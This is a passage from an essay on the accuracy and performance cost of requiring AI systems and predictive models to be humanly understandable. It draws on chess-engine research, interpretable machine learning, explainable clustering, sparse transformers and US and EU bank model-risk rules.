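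*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. If other strong systems are like this, an explanation in familiar terms will describe how the machine represents the position better than how it selects a move.

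### Keeping the search close to human play

Teaching brings people closer to the machine's plans. An owner can also pull the machine's plans closer to what people do, by making the search pay for every departure from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start with a model that imitates human players. It gives each possible move a probability τ, the chance that a human would play it. The agent then picks its own probabilities π so as to maximise

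expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another by averaging ln(π/τ) over the moves the agent plays. The number λ sets the penalty for playing unlike a human. If λ is zero, the agent just looks for the best move, and if λ is very large, it imitates people.

The best solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ × exp(u/λ), where u is the move's expected reward. To apply this to Move 37, suppose the reward is the chance of winning, and humans play the obvious move 40% of the time and Move 37 once in 10,000. The agent plays the two equally often if Move 37's expected reward is higher by λ × ln(0.4/0.0001), or about 8.3λ. Move 37 would have to raise the chance of winning by 8.3 percentage points if λ is 0.01, or by 0.8 points if λ is 0.001. So this version of the comprehension requirement discourages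 very strange moves but still allows them if they are good enough.

Jacob and colleagues didn't need a new method for chess and Go, because the usual tree search already behaves approximately as if it had a penalty for departing from the imitation model. They put that model inside the search and varied how strongly it guided the choice of moves. In chess they used Maia, which was trained on games by ordinary players on the website Lichess. The version trained on players rated about 1900 matched the human move 53.2% of the time without search, 54.3% with a moderate amount of influence from the search, and 52.4% with more. For a Go model trained on professional games, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%.

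Many of these settings also made the program much stronger. With some of them, it beat the plain imitation model in more than 90% of games and predicted human moves better than that model did. Strength and human-likeness therefore rise together up to a point, presumably because good human players also look ahead.

But these win rates are weak evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring understandable play, because the imitation model is a weak opponent, hundreds of Elo points below the players it is supposed to imitate. Measuring that loss in chess or Go would require a match between the human-like agent and the strongest unrestricted engine, which Jacob and colleagues didn't report. A rule allowing only the predicted move would also block much of what people do themselves, since even the best of these models misses the actual human move nearly half the time.

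Researchers compared human-like agents with unrestricted ones in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. Seven players move at the same time and have to cooperate to get ahead. With a very small penalty for departing from human-like play, the agent scored about 5% higher than the unrestricted searches and predicted human moves about 6% better. With a larger penalty, it predicted human moves as well as a model trained to imitate people and scored 1.4 times as much.

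In a mixed pool of eight programs, the agent with the small penalty scored 32.9% on average and an unrestricted search scored 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The margin is small, but it is plausible that requiring understandable plans loses almost no performance here, or even improves it. In Diplomacy, how good a move is depends on what the other players do, and a program that plays like them will probably also predict their moves well.

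Playing like people isn't quite the same as being understandable. A human-like move may come from a long calculation that nobody could follow, and a strange move may have a simple reason, like the bishop's detour. The penalty depends on whether people would have made the move, so it is closest to requiring that the overseer could have predicted the plan.

### When a weaker player has to take over

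People can also struggle with a plan because they have to continue it themselves. Chess players who copy a move from an engine often don't know what to do next. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) treats a strong player's moves as interpretable if a weaker player can follow them up effectively. This test requires no explanation, which is useful in chess because many moves have no short one.

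In their "stochastic tag team", a strong program and a weak one play on the same side, and a coin flip before each move decides which one makes it. The weak partner is the version of Maia trained on players rated about 1100, roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The opposing side pairs the same weak program with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. In a second game, "hand and brain", based on a variant that human players enjoy, the strong program names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses which piece of that type to move and where.

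Hamade and colleagues built three programs to replace Leela on one side:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's judgements, so it expects Maia's kind of moves.
- Expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and averages over who might make them.
- Attuned is a copy of Leela with extra training in games alongside Maia.

All three beat Leela's team in both games. Expector did best in the tag team, with about 66% of the points, and Tree did best in hand and brain, with 60%. Yet they lost badly to Leela in ordinary chess, where Expector scored 14% and Tree 0.5%, equivalent to Elo gaps of about 315 and 920 points. Playing weaker chess did not by itself help a team. When Maia played both roles, its side lost to Leela's, scoring 40% in hand and brain.

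In the tag-team games, Expector's team gained its advantage through its weaker partner's moves. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the chance of winning. Expector lost an average of 1.37 points per move and Leela lost 1.16, so Expector gave up about 0.2 points per move. But Expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. That difference of 0.84 points is about four times what Expector gave up.

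Part of that difference came from traps. Expector set them for the opposing Maia, as well as leaving positions that its own Maia could handle. Attuned didn't measurably help its partner's next move, and its gains came from traps and from effects later in the game. So not all of the 66% is a benefit of being easy to follow. An owner who gives her AI's plans to her own staff gets the part of the gain that comes from helping a partner, but she benefits from the traps only if a competitor's staff fall into them.

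If the owner cares about the team's result, the comprehension cost is negative in these experiments. If the machine never hands over, the same programs lose most of their games to Leela and the cost is large. The cost must turn positive somewhere between handing over half the moves and handing over none, but the experiments don't show where. Anna, who might have to run the company herself once in ten years, is much closer to the case where the machine never hands over. For her, whether the cost is positive or negative depends on how badly things go in that one year.

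The weak partners were programs, though Maia imitates people. Expector also had a model of the partner it would play with. When Hamade and colleagues paired it with models of 23 individual players and gave it only a general model of players at that level, its median score fell to 53.3%, though its wins with 18 of the 23 were still significant. Programs prepared for Maia lost when paired with a weak partner of a completely different design. So an AI that one group of people finds easy to work with may be hard for another, equally skilled group.

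### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

In engineering, a simulation can take the place of a game's rules. Radio chip designers usually start from regular metal shapes whose behaviour they can reason about, and adjust the dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (2024), Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary metal pattern would affect a signal, then searched for patterns that gave the behaviour they wanted.

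The method produces designs in minutes, and the team used it to design complete circuits that work over a wide range of frequencies. The patterns look random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional ones. He has also said that the program still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

Engineers can evaluate the patterns by simulating them in full and measuring the finished chip, but a rule requiring people to understand the patterns would exclude them. Allowing them clearly adds speed and a wider choice of shapes. These gains don't show how much better the best random-looking pattern performs than the best regular one for the same task.

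In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) compare a program's designs with the best human ones. Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers to measure tiny stretches of space caused by events such as black hole mergers. The program searched for the arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts that would be most sensitive under realistic constraints. Its best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times as large a volume of the universe as the human designs would. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing up to about 3.7 times as far.

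That is the largest gain in this section, and researchers could make sense of the designs afterwards. Krenn and colleagues analysed the best ones and found new physical ideas in them. In one case it took months to work out why the program had added a kilometres-long ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring seems to rest on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried. Insisting on understanding the design first would have delayed it by a few months, which hardly matters for an instrument that takes years to build but would be too long for a shipping company that has to answer a rival's move within days.

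Nobody has built these detectors yet, so the 50-fold figure comes from a simulation. Unlike the result of a chess game, it can be wrong if the simulation leaves something out, and a search for the highest score tends to exploit such omissions. A physicist who knows what the ring is for can ask whether a real one would lose too much light, but if she can't follow the design, she would have to build it to discover such a problem.

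## Simple models against opaque ones: how much accuracy is lost

Anna's port plan depends on thousands of forecasts, and an owner can insist on understanding forecasts as well as plans. A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a customer's size and payment history, and predicts an outcome, such as whether the customer will pay late. Researchers fit the model to past cases and test it on new ones. For these models, the comprehension cost is the accuracy an owner loses by using only those that people can understand. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued about its size for 25 years. The answer matters particularly to banks, which face rules on the matter.

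### What makes a model interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading defender of simple models, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no definition of "interpretable" suits every field. She says an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to somebody or keeps it consistent with what experts know. For a table of data with meaningful columns, the model is usually limited to a few parts, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

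A rule list is a short chain of if-then statements. Rudin's example uses three rules, involving only age and number of past crimes, to predict whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. A decision tree asks about one column at a time and branches on the answer. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(past crimes) + …

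A reader can look at each curve separately. In a linear model every curve is a straight line, so the risk of rearrest would have to change with age at a constant rate, whereas in a GAM it can fall and then level off.

A three-rule list easily passes Michie's old test, that a person can check the rules in her head, but a random forest fails it. A forest trains perhaps a hundred decision trees, each on a slightly altered version of the data, and combines their votes. Although a single tree is easy to follow, nobody can work through all the trees and their votes in her head.

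Many owners keep the opaque model, fit a simpler one to imitate its predictions, and present the simpler model as an explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation can never be completely faithful, because if it were, the owner could throw away the original and use the imitation. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and the owner doesn't know which ones.

A simple model that imitates an opaque one can also get the same answers for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. If the reasons Anna approved came from an imitation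 of her AI, they might not be the AI's reasons either.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, nearly three-quarters of the forms would contain at least one mistake. The three-rule list needs two facts, and Rudin reports that it predicts rearrest equally well.

### The Occam dilemma

Leo Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who developed random forests, took the opposite view. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that accuracy generally requires complicated methods, and called this the Occam dilemma, after the philosopher's advice to prefer simple explanations. He compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. These are five of the results, as the percentage of test cases each method got wrong:

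| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Handwritten letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

A single tree is less accurate than a forest, by about 1 point on the diabetes data to almost 11 on the digits data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards.

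Breiman's soybean cases are apparently the Illinois ones that Michie described, since the number of cases and the 19 diseases match. In Michie's account, a program's understandable rules got more than 99% right, better than both Breiman's forest and his tree. The two tests had different designs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an understandable model could do better than Breiman's tree.

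*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) mainly objects that Breiman judged simple models by weak examples. He built his decision trees with CART, a 1984 method he helped invent, which chooses each split by a rule of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. He concluded that trees predict only fairly well, but he had shown this only for CART's trees. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. His other example of a simple model was the linear model, which Rudin considers much too weak.

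Rudin also describes a case where using simple models improved accuracy. Her team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from records going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Because the power company's engineers could read the simple models, they noticed mistakes in the data and helped the team fix them. Those fixes improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm had. The most accurate predictors the team found were simple, though someone could use a simple model to clean up the data and then fit an opaque one to the result.

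Breiman's example for his side used data on 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each. Logistic regression got 17.4% of cases wrong and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled one measurement at a time to see which ones the forest relied on. It relied most on two, and a forest using either one alone got 14.3% wrong. Logistic regression had picked out two others as important, and using only those raised its error to 22.9%.

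Breiman took this as evidence that an opaque model can give better information than a simple one. But a forest that uses a single measurement is simple enough to draw as a curve. Someone who insisted on understanding the model could have used that curve, though they would have needed the full forest to find it. The curve was 2 points less accurate than the full forest and 3 points more accurate than logistic regression.

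### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. With 30 columns to choose from, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the best. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of a crime. It worried him because each equation leads to a different conclusion about which columns matter.

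Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training error is at most a small margin θ above the lowest in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. They see a large set as favorable to simple models, because one of its members may well be simple.

One of their theorems quantifies this. Suppose there are 100,000 complicated models, 1% of them are good, and the simple models are a random selection from the 100,000. The probability that a selection of n models misses all the good ones is about 0.99ⁿ. For 526 models that is about half a percent, so a simple class of that size almost certainly contains a good model. If only 0.1% of the complicated models are good, the simple class needs 5,156 members for the same probability.

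Semenova and colleagues admit that real simple models aren't a random selection. They also prove a version of their result that drops the random-selection assumption but requires the simple class to approximate the complicated one closely. That requirement seems reasonable for GAMs and many smooth relationships, but it fails if the best prediction depends on hundreds of columns together.

Noise strengthens the case for simple models. Suppose the outcome is partly chance, so that even a perfect model would be right only 70% of the time. A flexible model fitted to a few hundred cases will fit chance patterns in the data and do worse on new cases. The analyst then has to move to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) confirms this last step on 19 datasets, where the share of good models, called the Rashomon ratio,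 fell as the trees and linear models became more complex.

The same reasoning should apply to plans. If a thousand shipping plans would all earn within a million of the best one, Anna can probably understand at least one of them. But if a single plan earns far more than the rest, she can't infer from this reasoning that she will understand it.

### Recent tests on tables

Researchers have mostly used tabular data to test whether simple models are less accurate than opaque ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tuned seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) and seven standard machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Interpretable models could still be slightly less accurate on average.

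*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data. It found that generalised additive models were competitive with neural networks, especially on smaller datasets, and that the loss in accuracy was modest in many applications. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises results from 16 classification tasks in drug research, where simple models were only slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of models. However, *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models* (Hammann and Wouters) found that more explainable models were less accurate at estimating what a new product would cost to make.

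The largest recent test, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026), ran 16 interpretable methods on the whole of the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of datasets. It compared them only with one another, so the results can help an owner who has already decided to use a simple model, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost by not using an opaque one.

Opaque models have also improved since most of these comparisons. In 2026 the analyst firm AIMultiple benchmarked pretrained neural networks, which users can apply to a new table. It scored models by how often they rank a case with the outcome above a case without it, so guessing gets 50%. On small tables (1,000 rows or fewer) that contained only numbers, logistic regression scored 91.2% and the best network 93.7%. On small tables that the firm calls hybrid, logistic regression scored 77.5%. On larger hybrid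 tables, the best networks beat the best older methods, which are also opaque, by about two points.

A firm's own benchmark is weak evidence, and a good GAM would probably lose less accuracy than logistic regression did. But if the networks are two points better than the models that GAMs used to match, the accuracy lost by using simple models on tabular data has grown by about that much.

### Images and language

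Simple models do far worse on images. On the 16-by-16-pixel images of digits in Breiman's table, a single tree misread about 17%, a neural network 5.1%, and a support vector machine, another opaque method, 4.1%. On a larger set of digits, a method that averaged over 1,000 trees had an error rate of 0.7%, close to the human rate.

A column in a customer table always means the same thing, but a given pixel may be inked in one 7 and blank in another written slightly to the left, so three rules about pixels can't get very far. Rudin emphasises a different reason, which is that the correct label for an image involves no chance. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complicated model can keep removing errors until hardly any are left. This explanation fits language less well, because nobody can predict the next word of a sentence with certainty. The richness of the input probably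 matters as much as the lack of noise.

Rudin concedes that very complex neural networks dominate both fields. She had argued earlier that designers could make vision models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, for instance by having a model reason from similar past cases. Reasoning from cases is a looser standard than a list of rules that a person can check in their head.

Neural networks have no clear lead on tabular data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared them with random forests and similar combinations of decision trees on 45 datasets, and the trees generally won. A combination of hundreds of trees is also opaque, so results like this are not a victory for simple models, though people sometimes cite them as one.

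### A proved cost: clustering with a small tree

All these gaps come from experiments, so a better simple method might close them. In clustering, mathematicians have proved how large the loss can be.

Suppose Anna wants to sort her customers into ten groups by the tonnage they ship and how far it travels, and offer each group its own contract. In the k-medians problem, she picks k centres (here, ten) and assigns each customer to one of them, so that the sum of the customers' distances from their centres is as small as possible. A customer's distance from a centre is the difference in tonnage plus the difference in how far the goods travel, on some common scale. The best clustering may have slanted borders that depend on both features at once, which makes it hard to say why a customer belongs to one group and not another.

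*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed requiring the owner to assign customers with a small decision tree. The tree has one leaf per group, and each question compares one feature with a threshold, such as "more than 500 tonnes a year?" The price of explainability is the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind, for the worst possible data.

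Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians the price is at most

1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1).

The bound is 2 for two groups, about 3.83 for ten, and about 6.18 for a hundred, so it grows slowly with the number of groups. With a hundred groups, there is always a tree with a hundred leaves whose clustering cost is at most about 6.18 times that of the best unrestricted clustering.

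The proof is about a simple method that starts with the centres of a good clustering. It chooses a threshold at random from all those that separate some centres from others, then repeats this on each side until every centre is alone. Customers separated from their own centre have to join another one.

The harmonic numbers come from the worst case, in which a customer is at distance 1 from her own centre and the other k−1 centres are all at a large distance D in different directions. A random cut falls on a centre's direction with probability proportional to that centre's distance, so the first cut separates her from her own centre with probability about 1/((k−1)D). If it removes a distant centre instead, the next cut separates her with probability about 1/((k−2)D), and so on down to 1/D. These probabilities add up to H(k−1)/D. Separation adds about D to her distance, so the expected increase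 is about H(k−1), on top of the original 1.

Gupta and colleagues also constructed data on which, when k is large, every tree has a cost at least roughly ln k times the optimum, so no method can do much better in general. Such data is artificial, and they note that practical data often allows good trees.

The result also depends on how the owner measures the quality of a grouping. The k-means problem squares the distances, so one badly misplaced customer adds a lot to the total. In the worst case, the ratio of the explainable grouping's total to the best possible total grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

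Even when a good tree exists, the owner may not find it. Gupta and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee a tree whose loss is within about half of ln k times that of the best tree, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. She can therefore lose more performance than understandability requires if her search misses the best understandable option, as Breiman's search with CART may have.

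### Making a language model readable

Language models are near the opposite extreme from a three-rule list. They are built on transformers, neural networks whose units are connected by numbers called weights. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is in use, and a unit may take part in many unrelated computations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The sparsity was meant to encourage each model to keep each idea in one place.

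They measured readability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should close with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as many parts of the model as they could while the rest still did the task to a set standard. They removed a part by fixing it at its average value. The parts that remain are the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

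A person can check the complete circuit for quotation marks in her head. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and it did. Long lists also made dense models of similar ability fail. The researchers found this flaw by understanding the model, and Anna hopes to find flaws in a similar way by reading plans.

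Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model more readable but less capable. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both readability and capability, because training has more possible connections to choose from. The trade-off therefore improves with size, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

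Michie and Johnston's argument that machines keep getting cheaper works if understandability multiplies costs by two or three. If it multiplies them by several hundred, an owner with the same budget as her competitor would have to use a much weaker model and would lose quality.

The evidence for readability is also limited to easy cases. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, each in about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But explaining individual weights doesn't explain what millions of them do together. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

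They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark. This approach could be practical if the sparse model covered only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. But the dense model would still be the one acting, so Rudin's objection to explanations fitted afterwards would apply wherever the two models differ.

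### When the loss is near zero and when it is large

The evidence suggests that an owner loses little accuracy by using a simple model if the outcome depends partly on chance, the columns of her data have clear meanings, and she has hundreds or thousands of cases, not millions. The method also has to be a good one, such as a GAM or an optimised tree. She may gain accuracy if people who know the field can read the model and correct the data.

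The loss is likely to be large in the opposite circumstances. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) expects complicated models to be more accurate when the true relationship is complex, the data covers the range of each variable well, and there is enough data to fit such a model. Images and language meet all of these conditions. Very rigid simple models can also perform much worse. In k-means clustering, for example, one question about one feature can put a customer in the wrong group and greatly increase the clustering error.

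An owner can often find out in advance whether a simple model is likely to be as accurate as an opaque one. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard algorithms, which takes less computation than searching for the best simple model. If they all score about the same, a simple model that matches them probably exists and is worth looking for. Anna could do this for late payments because she has years of invoices to test on, but not for the port plan, because she doesn't have a large set of past port plans to compare.

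## Banks and investors: rules and habits that limit opaque models

Examiners check how a bank manages the models it uses to forecast which borrowers will repay, and the people it turns down have a legal right to know why. Investment funds have more freedom, but many have long refused to trade on a pattern in the data unless somebody can give an economic reason for it.

### What American examiners asked for

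From 2011 to 2026, American banks worked under the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. It covered any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, such as a credit score or a stress test.

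The agencies expected banks to validate each model in three ways:

- conceptual soundness, or whether the design and the choice of variables make sense and fit published research and industry practice
- ongoing monitoring, or whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change
- outcomes analysis, or whether its forecasts match what actually happened

They also wanted "effective challenge" from people independent enough to criticise the model, expert enough to find its limitations, and influential enough to get it changed. The bank had to document the model in enough detail for an outsider to understand how it works.

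An opaque model could meet these requirements in principle, and it would often do well on outcomes analysis. But a reviewer can't easily judge whether several hundred decision trees make sense, and explaining them in writing to an outsider is hard. The agencies also stated that model risk rises with complexity, and riskier models needed more review. A bank that wanted to replace its logistic regression therefore had to weigh a gain in accuracy, often small on this kind of data, against a slower and less certain approval. It is hard to know how many models banks gave up for this reason.

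In 2021, five agencies asked financial institutions how they used AI and what made it hard to manage, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). Some dealers feared that the questions would lead to rules against promising methods that are hard to explain, the trade press reported in *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*.

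The Bank of England took a similar approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, which asks banks to sort their models into tiers by risk. When banks assess an AI model's complexity, they may consider how hard it is to interpret and explain. An opaque model can therefore be placed in a higher tier and get closer scrutiny, but no tier forbids it.

### The replacement of April 2026

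On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say it sets no enforceable standards and promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they keep open the possibility of acting against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from managing models badly.

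The biggest change for opaque models is in how a bank can establish conceptual soundness. The agencies now accept that reviewing a model's theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparisons with other models "may be more practical" for others. Of the five strengths of the comprehension requirement, the old guidance leaned towards the one that requires understanding a model's reasons after some teaching. The new guidance lets a bank evaluate a model without understanding its reasons, though it still treats complexity as a source of risk.

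The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models and the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. The second risk is close to the comprehension cost. The agencies don't put it that way, but they do write that models are essential to keeping banks competitive.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must choose their own controls for both. If Anna ran a bank, the guidance would cover her late-payment forecasts but not the AI that proposed the port plan.

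The OCC promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic systems. They had apparently not issued it by early December 2026. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has published its own request for information, but that one concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

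The OCC has given its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance excluded, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026) and creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, along with how much harm a wrong action could do, whether the bank could reverse it, and how much the system may do by itself. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

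Sources told Reuters that examiners have also been asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). An audit trail shows what an agent did and when, which would help a bank reverse a bad payment. But Anna could read a complete record of her port plan and still not know why it should work.

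Many firms understand their systems less well than the old guidance assumed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed this largely to models bought from outside suppliers, who may understand them better. The American agencies still advise banks to learn about the design and data of a supplier's model, even if the supplier won't share the code.

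### Reasons for refusing a loan

Even if examiners accept an opaque model, an American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

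The duty to give reasons applies to each decision, which is less demanding than having to understand the whole model. A lender can use a model made of hundreds of decision trees and calculate which facts about an applicant lowered her score the most. But the lender must give the actual reasons, so Rudin's objection to explaining an opaque model with a simpler model that imitates it applies here too.

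The EU's Court of Justice ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused somebody a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated the person a poor credit risk. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to disclose.

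So a lender with a readable formula still owes the applicant an explanation. A lender with an opaque model may be able to provide one by rerunning the model with a higher income or fewer missed payments to see whether the decision changes. The ruling probably reduces lenders' accuracy very little. But such an explanation gives the applicant only a small part of what an overseer would want, since she learns what would have changed her own result but not whether the model is any good.

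The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk.

### A regulator who can see part of the model

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) studied how much a lender would lose if it could use only models that its regulator could read in full, and whether a less strict rule could still protect borrowers. They built a mathematical model of the lender and regulator, then applied it to American credit records.

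The lender builds a score that predicts whether an applicant will repay. The regulator wants a somewhat different score, perhaps one that treats racial groups more equally, and she can't take in the whole of a complex model. She sees a summary of it, which is a linear regression of the scores on a handful of variables. She decides what weight each of those variables must have in the summary, and the lender chooses the most accurate score that complies. The result is

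score = the regulator's weights on the summary variables + whatever the summary leaves out of the lender's preferred score.

She could instead allow only linear models on a few variables. The second part would then disappear, and she would control the whole score but lose all the information in the rest of the data.

Suppose a lender prefers the score f and its regulator prefers g. If the regulator allows only simple models, she loses whatever part of g a few variables can't express. If she allows a complex model with a summary, she loses whatever part of their disagreement, f − g, a few variables can't express. The summary is therefore better for her if the disagreement is easier to describe than g, which is usually true unless the two want very different scores.

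What a summary reveals also depends on which variables it includes. In an example from the paper, a lender knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. People with such a line repay more reliably in good times and less reliably in bad times. The lender uses the average effect, but a regulator who worries about recessions wants the line to count against the applicant. Past default explains more about the scores in general, so a summary meant to describe the model as fully as possible would report the weight on past default and would not reveal the disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of summary "agnostic". A "targeted" summary uses the variables that best predict where the two parties disagree, in this case the credit line.

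The regulator needs no summary if it and the lender agree on who is likely to repay but care about different groups of borrowers. A fully flexible model can then be right about every group, while a simple one has to favour some groups over others, so forcing the lender to use a simple model creates a conflict between lender and regulator.

Blattner and colleagues ran the test on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per file. They predicted whether each person would default within two years. The complex model used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the summaries also used five. Applicants got a card if their predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

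In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, and the average squared error of the predictions (lower is better).

| Model | Approval gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
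| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

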